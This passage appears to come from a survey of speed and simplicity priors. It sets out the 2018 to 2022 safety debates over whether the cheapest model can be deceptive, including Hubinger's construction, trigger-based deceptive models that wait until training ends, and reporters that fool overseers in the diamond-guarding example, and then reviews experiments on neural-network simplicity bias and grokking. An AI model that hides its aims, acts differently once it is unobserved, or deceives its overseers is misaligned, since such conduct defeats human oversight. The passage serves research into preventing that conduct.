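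Another reply is to penalise both running time and description length, which requires deciding how to weigh one against the other. Steiner wrote the combined penalty as F(length) + G(time). In his example, a table of N mathematical results has a length proportional to N. The shortest general program needs only about log N bits, but its running time grows faster than any computable function. Unless F rises very steeply or G very slowly, the table has the lower penalty once N is large enough. cousin_it replied that the speed prior uses length + log(time). The table is still eventually penalised less than a rule whose running time grows like 2^(2^N), because the logarithm of that time, 2^N, soon exceeds the table's length.

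If the penalty on time is too small, the preferred program can be far too slow to use. In the same discussion, Wei Dai described a short program that searches through all proofs of up to 10^100 symbols and then prints which statements it has proved or disproved. It would match all the data that cousin_it proposed to use, so Solomonoff's prior would end up giving nearly all its weight to programs like it. Dai called the result useless "both conceptually and for practical purposes".

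For rules with a moderate running time, the exchange rate between time and bits determines how much data is needed before the rule has a lower score than the table. Suppose a rule takes 500 bits and 2^20 steps, a table takes 20 bits per example and 20 steps, and each doubling of running time adds c bits to a model's score. With N examples, the rule has the lower score once 20N exceeds 500 + 15.7c. This happens at 26 examples if c is 1, at 104 if c is 100, and at about 7,900 if c is 10,000. The table grows with the data while the time it saves stays the same, so the rule eventually has the lower score at any fixed rate.

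No one in these discussions derived the right rate. Manfred wanted to weigh the expected benefit of accurate predictions against the time and energy needed to make them. In 2018, Steiner tried to turn this idea into a formula but could not, because very rare worst cases dominated the calculation.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests starting with a tight limit on how long a network may compute, then raising it in small steps until the network performs well. According to the post, training should find the simplest program that works within each limit. The developer would have to measure performance on new cases, because a network large enough to hold the table could perform well on the training data at a very low limit.

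The post accepts that a pure speed prior fails, but argues that moving some way towards a lookup table is useful. A Go program with good learned heuristics beats one that reasons from the rules alone with the same computing budget, even though heuristics are partly stored answers. A commenter replied that making an algorithm more specialised also makes it less likely to work on other kinds of input.

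Hubinger prefers circuit size because it leaves no rate to choose, but it does this by in effect fixing one particular rate, and the spheres example shows that this rate can be wrong.

### Circuits whose wires take time and space

The commenter who gave the last-bit example also proposed "realizable-speed" priors. These priors start from a model of physics and give the most weight to the algorithm that would produce the answer soonest under that model. In a simple version, the circuit is a three-dimensional object. Each gate takes up some space and time, wires take up space and time in proportion to their length, and no parts may overlap.

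Such a prior makes lookups in large tables slow, because a signal can reach only a limited volume in a given time. That volume grows as the cube of the time, so looking up one of N entries takes time proportional to the cube root of N. Ignoring constants, a lookup takes 100 units of time for a million entries and 1,000 for a billion, compared with about 20 and 30 if the time grew as the base-2 logarithm of N. If the circuit also has to get rid of heat through its surface, the time grows as the square root of N, to 1,000 and about 32,000 units.

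*Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* makes a similar estimate for circuits in general. A typical function of n bits needs roughly 2^n/n gates, and laying them out takes wires whose length in gate widths is the square root of that number. This is about 230 gate widths for 20 bits and about 6,000 for 30 bits.

Unlike a circuit-size prior, the proposed realizable-speed prior takes depth and layout into account. A circuit-size prior prefers a circuit with one gate fewer even if it is ten times as deep, while a realizable-speed prior would usually choose the shallower one. It would also tend to prefer two separate circuits of N/2 gates each to one tangled circuit of N − 1 gates, because their wires can be shorter. The commenter expects this to favour models that break a problem into parts, but calls the idea untested. The realizable-speed prior would still favour the limited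 adder, which has fewer levels and shorter connections than full lookahead.

### Penalising gates that training never used

*Training Trace Priors* proposes a penalty based on what each gate does during training. The penalty is meant to catch deceptive models, which may contain parts that become active only after training, but it also changes which models generalise.

The first version favours gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. This would penalise a model for having a separate part that recognises dogs if dogs are rare in the training data. A second version only requires each gate to output each value at least q times, where q is much smaller than the number of examples. A gate whose output never changes should be replaced with a constant. Neither version is a complete prior, because each must be combined with another prior, such as a penalty on complexity, to make the total weight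 finite.

If q is 10 and each training input occurs once, the second version penalises a lookup table heavily. The last AND gate for each stored input outputs 1 only on that input, so a table of 1,000 inputs has at least 1,000 gates that fall short of q. The penalty does not depend on depth, so a deep general rule can be preferred to the table.

With the spheres, however, the penalty leads to the same mistake as a speed prior. A gate that detects collisions between two distant spheres outputs 0 throughout training, so the penalty favours removing it.

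The result for addition depends on the circuit. In the schoolbook circuit, each position passes a carry only to the next one, so training on short carries tests all the gates needed for much longer ones. A lookahead circuit may contain gates that output 1 only when a carry comes from more than eight positions away, and the prior would penalise these gates.

One commenter made the related point that a model trained on sums such as 3 + 7 may run exactly the same algorithm when it later adds 10 and 2. The commenter meant this as an objection, since unwanted behaviour could also come from gates that were active in training.

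A model can also evade the penalty. Another commenter described a network with two halves, in which each unit in one half does the opposite of its partner in the other. If the input selects one half at random, every unit is active half the time, whatever the network computes. The author replied that this doubles the circuit's size, which a circuit-size penalty would discourage. But the author worried about tricks that need less extra circuitry and move a calculation to different gates on different inputs.

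The same commenter doubted that the idea would work for neural networks. If every training picture shows a dog, the best circuit is a single constant wire, but gradient descent cannot replace a large random network with a wire in one step. It has to change the weights gradually under pressure from the penalty, and may find a convoluted solution that satisfies the penalty without being simpler. The author agreed that a well-behaved prior over circuits can work badly as a penalty in network training.

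## Whether the cheapest model can still be deceptive, 2018 to 2022

A deceptive model gives the right answers in training because that serves some other aim, so no training example counts against it and only the learner's prior can. But deception takes computation, since the model has to work out that cooperating is worthwhile or check whether training is over. Between 2018 and 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether penalising computation would therefore exclude deceptive models.

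### Why a short program might contain an agent

The debate grew out of a worry about priors that ignore running time, such as Solomonoff's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that Solomonoff's prior could favour a program that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) summarises the argument. A few rules can specify a whole simulated universe. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces very complicated patterns from simple rules for turning the cells of a grid on and off. With unlimited running time, intelligent beings would probably evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that someone elsewhere uses the prior to make decisions, and make their universe output that person's data correctly until an important prediction comes up. The program that simulates their universe would fit all the data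 so far, and the prior would not penalise its enormous running time. If that program were 400 bits long and the shortest ordinary explanation were 420, the program would have about a million times as much weight.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so the simulated beings could not use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* recalls a different doubt, then describes a partial change of mind. The doubt was that if the prior gives significant weight to the possibility that we live in such a simulation, perhaps we should too, and then its predictions are not an attack.

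Another version of the argument does not depend on simulated universes. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger writes that for a complex enough task, the shortest program is probably a powerful general optimiser with a very simple objective. Few simple objectives are the ones people intend, but many of these optimisers would still perform well in training, because being selected helps them pursue their objectives later. Hubinger adds that this argument does not apply directly to real machine learning systems. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also argues that a bias towards simple solutions can favour misaligned ones, even when the data show that the intended behaviour is best.

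### Christiano's question about the smallest circuit

In 2018 Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. He suspected it could not, because a smaller circuit could solve the same problem without reasoning about whether to cooperate.

Suppose a circuit has 10,000 gates, and 500 of them compute whether solving the problem serves the circuit's own aim. The answer is yes on every input the problem covers. Replacing those 500 gates with a constant "yes" leaves a circuit of 9,500 gates that solves the problem equally well and no longer has a check that could make it stop cooperating. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest one that solves the problem.

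Christiano's second intuition was that a deceptive circuit that gives the right answers must contain the computation that finds them, so it should be possible to extract that part and discard the rest. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes a similar case, in which an agent needs a rocket that can reach Neptune. The agent can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. Their design may work but also serve their own purposes, for instance through robots hidden on board. An ideal agent might avoid this by learning from the aliens' reasoning instead of trusting their design. A follow-up, *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, argues that this probably does not always work, and that even the most efficient agents are likely to spend some resources guarding against their own parts.

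Either intuition is hard to prove. No one had an exact definition of a deceptive circuit, and cryptographic scrambling could mix its parts so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could separate them. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it. *exorcizing the speed prior* argues that a speed prior gives deceptive agents little weight, but calls this argument "very fake".

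Two kinds of case also fall outside the question. A circuit that predicts the moves of a deceitful opponent has to model deceit, whatever its size. A small circuit can also pursue the wrong aim without any hidden reasoning. Evolution gave humans a taste for certain foods, and following that taste takes less computation than working out from first principles what will help them reproduce. A minimal circuit might contain similar shortcuts and follow them where they no longer help. Christiano accepted this point and said that his intuition covered only circuits that cooperate for an ulterior reason.

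### Why a cheap circuit might contain a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) turned Christiano's suspicion into the conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a "mesa-optimizer", a learned model that itself searches for whatever scores well on some objective. A penalty on time should favour models that learn good rules of thumb during training over models that have to search on every run.

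The same paper gives a reason why varied tasks push the other way. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training has P bits to spend on N tasks that each need a different policy. Building a model that can do x bits of search during a run costs f(x) of them, and the rest go into tuning, split equally among the tasks. Each task then receives

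(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 tasks, the best x is 5, and tuning supplies 997.5 bits per task compared with 5 from search. With 100 tasks, the best x is 50, and tuning supplies only 75 bits per task. With 200 tasks, x reaches its maximum of 100, and search supplies all the bits. Tuning supplies less per task as the number of tasks grows because it is divided among them, while search can be used entirely on the current task.

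The formula does not penalise the time the search takes, so it does not refute the conjecture. It shows that a time penalty has to outweigh an advantage that grows with the variety of the tasks.

### Hubinger's construction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger gave a five-step argument that Christiano's suspicion is wrong if a small circuit can contain a search for policies.

1. Take a family of tasks, such as classifying images according to different sets of labelled examples. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on the family works by searching for a policy and then running it.
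2. Assume that on one task in the family, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the family into a single large task. Each run starts in one of the original tasks, chosen with equal probability, and stays there until the end.
4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the family. The same circuits therefore reach B in both cases, and the smallest of them is the searching circuit from step 1.
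5. Count a circuit as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one situation. The combined task includes the one from step 2, so its smallest circuit is deceptive.

Steps 3 to 5 are routine, so the argument depends on the two assumptions. The penalty on computation applies to the whole circuit, which has to find a policy as well as run it, and the fastest search does not find the fastest model. This explains the second assumption, which may seem odd because the penalty was supposed to remove deceptive policies.

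Suppose two policies solve a task. One takes 20 bits to write down and runs for a million steps, while the other takes 40 bits and runs for a thousand. Trying every 20-bit program for a million steps takes about 10^12 steps, and trying every 40-bit program for a thousand steps takes about 10^15. The search for the shorter policy therefore takes a thousandth as many steps, even though that policy runs for a thousand times longer. If short programs tend to be deceptive, as Christiano feared, then penalising total computation can favour a circuit that finds and runs a deceptive program.

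### Hardcoded answers and a proof that fits any property

One commenter noticed that the proof would work for any property in place of deception. It also does not use the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a family with one member. The questions about families and single tasks are therefore equivalent, and the proof does not answer either.

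Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general. He said that the account of search makes the assumptions plausible for deception, but that he would be much less confident in them for other properties.

Another commenter disputed the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster. If a minimal circuit omits unnecessary reasoning about whether to cooperate, it should also omit unnecessary search. It could hardcode the result, for example with nested conditions that identify the task and apply the best policy for it.

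Hubinger answered that, with enough tasks, hardcoding a policy for each one takes more gates than a learning algorithm does. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a billion, the algorithm is smaller once the family has more than a million tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he expected a method such as gradient descent to need fewer gates than any table of answers.

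The commenter conceded that a table would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than learning. Hubinger's example shows that a search can be efficient, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because the search returns only the position of a minimum, which cannot deceive anyone. The construction needs a family for which the method that uses the least computation is to search for policies complex enough to have their own aims. No one in the exchange gave a worked example of such a family.

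### Whether the search for small circuits is to blame

Christiano later accepted Hubinger's argument as a reasonably convincing reason to think that minimal circuits can be deceptive. He then asked the narrower question of whether the search for small circuits causes the deception or only happens alongside it. In Hubinger's construction, selecting for small size produces a circuit that does try to solve the tasks. That circuit runs a second search, which does not select for small circuits, and this second search produces the deceptive policy.

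If selecting for low computation is safe and works well enough, the remaining problem is to get the trained model to search in the same way. Christiano sketched how that might happen. An outer model has to forecast something people cannot check directly, so it searches for a smaller model and reports that model's forecast. A safe search and an unsafe one may lead to different forecasts. Evaluators who understand why the safe search is more trustworthy will prefer its forecast, and training on their ratings will lead the outer model to use the safe search. Christiano considered it entirely unclear whether this would work, but did not think Hubinger's construction was a reason to give up on speed priors.

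Hubinger had called this problem "forwarding the guarantee", and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats it as the central difficulty. Even in a simple case, a prior can favour a search that uses a different prior. Suppose a program's score is its length in bits plus half a bit for each doubling of its running time, with lower scores preferred. A 1,000-bit program that takes 2^2,000 steps then scores 2,000. Levin search would find it in about 2^3,000 steps, which adds only 1,500 bits to the search's short description, so the search scores better than the program. But Levin search ranks candidates by a different rule, adding a full bit for each doubling.

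If each doubling of the number of steps adds one bit, the program scores 3,000 and Levin search scores slightly more, so the prior no longer favours the search. It could still favour a better search. One that found the program after 2^500 trials of 2^2,000 steps each would score 2,500 plus the length of its own short description, and it would find the programs that are easiest for it to reach.

To pass itself on, a prior would have to favour searches that apply the same prior. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes two attempts to find such a prior. One used a search that runs more and more programs in parallel, but small changes to the search abruptly changed which programs it favoured. The other used tree-shaped circuits, in which no result feeds into more than one later gate, but these circuits seemed too limited to solve interesting problems.

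### Storing an aim or deriving it on every run

In 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defended a penalty on both length and running time. It leaves the problem of inner search mostly aside and compares three models that perform equally well in training:

- The honest model stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it.
- The fast deceptive model stores that objective, a different aim and a test for whether training is over. It might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no one is known to have factored.
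- The simple deceptive model stores only a very simple aim. On each run it works out that it has to pass training to achieve this aim, and then what the training objective is.

The fast deceptive model is longer than the honest one, and slower because it runs the test, so both penalties count against it. The simple deceptive model is shorter than the honest one but slower, so it ranks above the honest one only if storing the training objective adds a larger penalty than rederiving it on every run.

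In a reply to a commenter, the post's author gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. An honest model with the rule "do what people seem to want" only has to detect that the customer wants polite help. A model that aims to make paperclips has to detect this too, and must also compute that it can make few paperclips now, may be able to make more later, and should therefore do what its overseers want. The post argues that storing the objective usually takes less computation than deriving it, since a search for a fact has to consider wrong candidates. It calls this intuition vague and suggests looking for measurements in the history of chess programs, where better heuristics have replaced large amounts of computation.

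Kt favours the deceptive model in a simple example. Suppose the training objective takes 200 bits and the simple aim takes 10, so the honest model is 190 bits longer. If rederiving the objective makes each run of the deceptive model a thousand times as long, Kt adds only about 10 bits, and the deceptive model's total is still 180 bits lower. The honest model would have the lower total only if each doubling of running time added more than 19 bits. Even a search through all 2^200 possible objectives, with each trial taking as long as the rest of the run, would add only 200 bits. Any faster method of rederiving the objective would add less, so the argument needs a much heavier penalty on time than Levin's.

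One way to penalise computation more heavily is to set a strict limit on running time, which the post recommends raising gradually. But the limit has to be precise. If the task takes a billion steps and rederiving the objective takes a million, the limit has to fall within a gap of 0.1%.

Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, prefers penalising a model's average run time rather than its longest, because a limit on the longest run leaves time to spare on easy inputs. Suppose 99 inputs need 1,000 steps each and one needs a million. A model that spends 50,000 extra steps scheming on each easy input raises the average from 10,990 steps to 60,490, while the maximum stays at a million.

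Colognese suggests imposing such a penalty by letting a network answer at an early layer and penalising it for using later ones. An already deceptive network might evade this by leaving a key part of the task until last, so that it has more time to compute.

### Memory and aims acquired early

Every version of this argument is weaker if the model keeps memory between runs. A model that works out the training objective once can save it and reuse it. A derivation that takes a billion steps and serves a million runs adds an average of only 1,000 steps per run. Hubinger made this objection in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* had already pointed out that memory reduces the pressure to compute quickly. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts the objection and recommends building systems that keep no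 memory between runs.

The argument also assumes that training finds the model with the highest weight under the prior. But training changes a model gradually, and a model may acquire an unintended aim early, before it can represent that it is in training. If it later starts to behave well to protect that aim, training may never reach an honest model that uses less computation, even if one exists. The post sets this possibility aside, along with models that have the wrong aim but do not hide it.

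One commenter doubted that real networks contain a general optimiser into which different aims can be inserted, as the three models seem to require. The post's author replied that the argument becomes stronger if an aim consists of many heuristics, because a deceptive model would then need more space to hold a second aim. The commenter also described a model that guards a diamond and learns to fool the cameras its trainers rely on. The author agreed that the argument does not cover this case, because the model is not concealing a separate aim.

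Hubinger still doubted that a speed prior alone could prevent deception. He thought moving towards one would probably make models safer, but might also make them less capable.

### Honest answers and imitated beliefs

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied a time penalty to a related problem. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor's internal calculations may reflect this even when the predicted video looks normal. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

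People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two kinds of reporter fit those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's calculations into human terms, so it reports a hidden theft. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks convincing.

Christiano and his co-authors hoped that a time penalty would favour the translator, because the translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question.

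The advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. Suppose simulating a person takes 10^12 steps, and translation takes one step for every hundred variables in the predictor. Translation then takes fewer steps than simulation if the predictor has 10^13 variables (10^11 steps), but more if it has 10^15 (10^13 steps).

This does not rule the idea out, because no one can carry out human inference perfectly. A simulator could keep improving with more computation, while a translator would reuse the predictor's work, and that saving might grow with the predictor. The training questions would have to be hard enough for this to matter, but not so hard that the simulator and the translator both fail, as they would if the answer depended on breaking a strong code. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that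 such a data set exists, and left the search for one to further research.

In reply, *Musings on the Speed Prior* raises the same difficulty here as it does for deception. A prior that penalises only time favours a lookup table, so the prior must also penalise length. The translator may then be so much longer than the simulator that its speed does not make up for the extra length.

A penalty on computation can also favour a reporter that answers too soon. Suppose the penalty increases with each part of the predictor's calculation that the reporter reads. A robber makes the camera permanently show an untouched diamond, then decides whether to steal it. Once the tampering is complete, a viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still steal it. A reporter can save computation by reading no further and answering that the diamond is safe.

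In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report on eliciting latent knowledge, offered prizes for better methods. Its *ELK prize results* list 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The centre found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. Several of these counterexamples again rest on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's calculations.

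## What trained neural networks are measured to prefer, 2018 to 2026

A standard neural network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input. For example, a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output has 1,920 connection weights, so it carries out 1,920 multiplications per input, whether it has learned to compute parity or to output 0 every time. Training changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so it does not directly reward a faster rule. Some networks can repeat a layer or answer early, but the main experiments on inductive bias used networks that cannot.

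Something else must determine which function training finds among those that fit the data. Researchers have mostly studied how often random weights produce a function and how large the weights must be to compute it.

### How often random weights produce each function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, experimented with the seven-input network just described. The truth table of a seven-bit function has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. They drew all the weights at random, for instance from a Gaussian distribution, and recorded which function the network computed, repeating this up to 10 billion times. The share of draws that give a function f estimates its probability P(f), which acts as the network's prior before training.

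A few functions came up again and again in the 10 billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The function in rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the draws. If this formula holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can only check about the first ten of those orders.

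The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing files. The method splits the 128-bit string into "words", starting a new word at each sequence that has not appeared before, so a repetitive string has few words. The complexity K is seven times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. No function of high complexity had a high probability, and the upper limit on P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants for the network.

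They also used this prior in a version of the Occam bound that replaces the weight of a single function with the total weight of all the functions that fit the training data. This version assumes that training picks among these functions roughly in proportion to their weight. For a network trained on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits with two possible labels, the bound on the error was 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. This bound implies that a network with random weights would get all 10,000 labels right with a probability of about 2^(−2,000), compared with 2^(−10,000) for coin tosses. For small colour photographs, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32%.

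### What happens when the bias is weaker

These results left open whether the bias towards simple functions is what makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the bias. Their networks had ten layers and used tanh, an S-shaped function, to calculate each unit's output. Large weights in these networks amplify small differences between inputs from layer to layer, so large random weights produce complex functions more often. They compared starting weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8.

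Both kinds of network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every one right, and were then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on any target. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias toward simple functions made many more errors than those with the stronger bias. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. The networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the others usually learned a more complex one.

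Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. It was still too weak, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has the same total weight, which is roughly what Mingard and colleagues found for a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total weight at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so the functions of complexity 120 together have about a million times the weight of those of complexity 20. The same imbalance makes 2^(−s) a poor prior for functions that need s gates.

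Mingard and colleagues also used the random draws to predict the results of training. They multiplied the total weight at each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the training data. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predicted complexities closely matched those of the functions found in 1,000 training runs. In this setting, gradient descent seems to add little to the preference already present in random weights.

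That may not be true of larger models, where Mingard and colleagues expect gradient descent to add its own biases, partly by learning useful features of the data. They found the same pattern on handwritten digits and colour photographs, where larger starting weights led to more complex functions and more errors. However, they could not calculate the predictions for systems of that size. The small experiments used a variant of gradient descent that concentrates on the examples a network still gets wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced it because ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit all the examples.

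### Short descriptions or small circuits

A function that random weights often produce could have a short description, a small circuit, or both. Lempel-Ziv complexity cannot distinguish these cases because it only measures repetition, and repetition in a function's outputs usually makes both its description and its circuit smaller. The circuit can compute the repeated part once and send the result to several places.

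It also misses regularities that take computation to find. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention the digits of π, which a measure of this kind would class as highly complex even though a short program can print them. They also expect networks to be unable to predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator, even though its program is short and fast. If so, the bias is narrower than a preference for short programs or a preference for small circuits.

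Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other complexity measures, including the proportion of ones among the outputs and how often the output changes when one or two input bits flip. A function's probability fell as its complexity rose on every measure. One measure counts the operations in a short formula for the function. This count can be much larger than circuit size because the formula has to be an OR of ANDs. Parity of seven bits has a circuit of 24 gates, but a formula of that kind needs 64 terms with seven inputs each, or 447 ANDs and ORs.

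The two priors also can't differ much on functions of only seven inputs, because splitting on one input at a time gives every such function a circuit of at most 112 gates. An experiment to separate the priors would need functions that have short descriptions but need large circuits. One example is the first 128-bit truth table, in numerical order, that needs the maximum number of gates. A short program can find it by trying every circuit for every table, though this would take far too long to run. Neither group reports a test on functions of this kind.

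Speed priors and circuit-size priors both rank parity highly, but a bias towards functions of low degree would count against it. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) cites earlier findings that many networks have such a bias. Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities of different groups of inputs, and its degree is the size of the largest group in that sum. Parity of seven bits has degree 7, the highest possible for seven inputs.

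### Double descent

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger cited experiments that vary a network's size as evidence against speed priors. As the network grows, its error on new cases falls, then rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit all the training data. If it grows further, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent. According to *Bow-tie architectures in biological and artificial neural networks*, the error is still high when networks first exceed the size needed to fit the data, and falls only once they are much larger.

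Larger networks need more computation, so Hubinger used network size as a proxy for slowness. By that measure, the fastest model that fits the data is the smallest network that fits it, and test error peaks at that size. He concluded that speed priors generalise badly when applied to real networks.

A commenter replied that double descent experiments usually vary a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Units in the same layer can compute at the same time, so a wider network need not take longer to run. Widening two neighbouring layers from 40 to 400 units raises the multiplications between them from 1,600 to 160,000, but the number of layers stays the same. Double descent is therefore stronger evidence against penalising total computation than against penalising sequential steps.

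Hubinger gave a similar reply in defence of speed priors. Scaling studies have found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth need not harm performance. He noted that this defence means abandoning speed priors that penalise total size or average running time. The evidence also shows only that shallower networks can do as well within the range tested, not that preferring them improves generalisation.

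The size of a network is a doubtful measure of the size of what it has learned, although both replies assume it. A network with a million weights can compute OR, which a circuit with one gate can also compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to express nearly all functions, adding weights should hardly change P(f). Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, likewise distinguish a network's width, which affects how much it can represent, from its inductive bias.

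The smallest network that fits the data is also not simple in the sense of the Occam bound. Suppose 1,000 weights are just enough to fit 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes 32,000 bits to describe, while the labels take only 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. A larger network takes even more bits and yet often generalises better. Double descent is good evidence against choosing the smallest network that training can fit. It is much weaker evidence about a prior that would choose the smallest Boolean circuit, because no one can find that circuit for realistic data and test it.

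### Grokking and the size of the weights

In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that got every training example right early on but failed on new cases until much later in training. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. Since the networks already fit the training data before they generalise, something other than training accuracy must favour the later solution.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. Training then minimises

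prediction loss + α × (weight norm)² / 2

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when the network gets every answer right, it can reduce its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Together, the prediction loss and weight decay favour whichever mechanism produces high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such a mechanism an efficient "circuit", although it does not consist of logic gates.

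One hypothesis is that a network can develop two mechanisms, one that memorises the training examples and forms quickly, and another that follows the general rule and forms slowly. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the general rule needs the same weights however many there are. With enough data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does, and training gradually strengthens it at the expense of memorisation. A prior that penalises length favours a rule over a lookup table in the same way, but here the penalty is on weight norm. Both mechanisms run inside the same network and take the same time, so speed does not affect the outcome.

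Varma and colleagues first checked this reasoning in a simulation. It contained two fixed tables of answers, one correct on all cases and one correct only on the training cases, and gradient descent adjusted how much each contributed to the output. Grokking occurred when the fully correct table was more efficient than the other but slower to gain strength. When they made it the less efficient of the two, the error on new cases never fell. When both tables gained strength equally fast, that error fell from the start.

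The theory also predicts a critical amount of data, above which the general rule is more efficient than memorising. Suppose that, for equally high scores, memorising adds 2 to the squared norm for each example, while the rule needs 400 in total. The critical amount is then 200 examples. A network that has learned the rule from 1,000 examples should lose it if training continues on only 100 of them. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal in real networks and called it ungrokking. They also found networks trained on close to the critical amount of data that improved late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy on new examples.

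Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because few other explanations predict it. Forgetting usually involves training on new material, but ungrokking only requires removing examples from the training set. The theory also predicts that the critical amount of training data does not depend on the strength of weight decay, since α multiplies the penalty on both mechanisms equally.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites a later and more general account of the process, in which a network first finds weights that fit the data and then moves towards a smaller norm while still fitting it. Theorists have since proved links between a small weight norm and small circuits or short programs, but the grokking experiments measured only the norm.

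Teney and colleagues instead attribute grokking to a mismatch between the task and the network's inductive bias. They replaced the usual activation function with one optimised for the task. On addition modulo 27, where sums start again from 0 after 26, the new networks learned about ten times as fast and the delay before generalisation nearly disappeared.

The two explanations are compatible. In Varma and colleagues' account, grokking occurs only if the general rule forms slowly, and a better-suited network could form it sooner. Neither explains why some of Teney and colleagues' networks lost accuracy on new cases when training continued.

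### Tasks where another bias works better

Teney and colleagues then asked whether the bias towards simple functions is always useful. They changed the network's activation function, which turns the weighted sum of a unit's inputs into the unit's output. The usual choice is ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. They replaced it with a curve made of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. Each round started with new random weights so that the curve would work for more than one network.

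This search barely improved image classification. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smoother version that closely resembles the widely used GeLU. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had already come close to the best choice by trial and error, since much of the field developed around image tasks.

The results changed when the networks had to output the class number of the same images as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing one of ten classes. ReLU networks did worse on this task than on classification, and networks with the new activation functions did clearly better than them. The outputs of the networks with the new functions also varied more between training examples. Teney and colleagues use this variation to measure complexity.

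On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. The new activation functions closed the gap. A version with a separate function for each column sometimes beat the trees, because it could produce the same sharp boundaries. Such boundaries suit tables, where a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.

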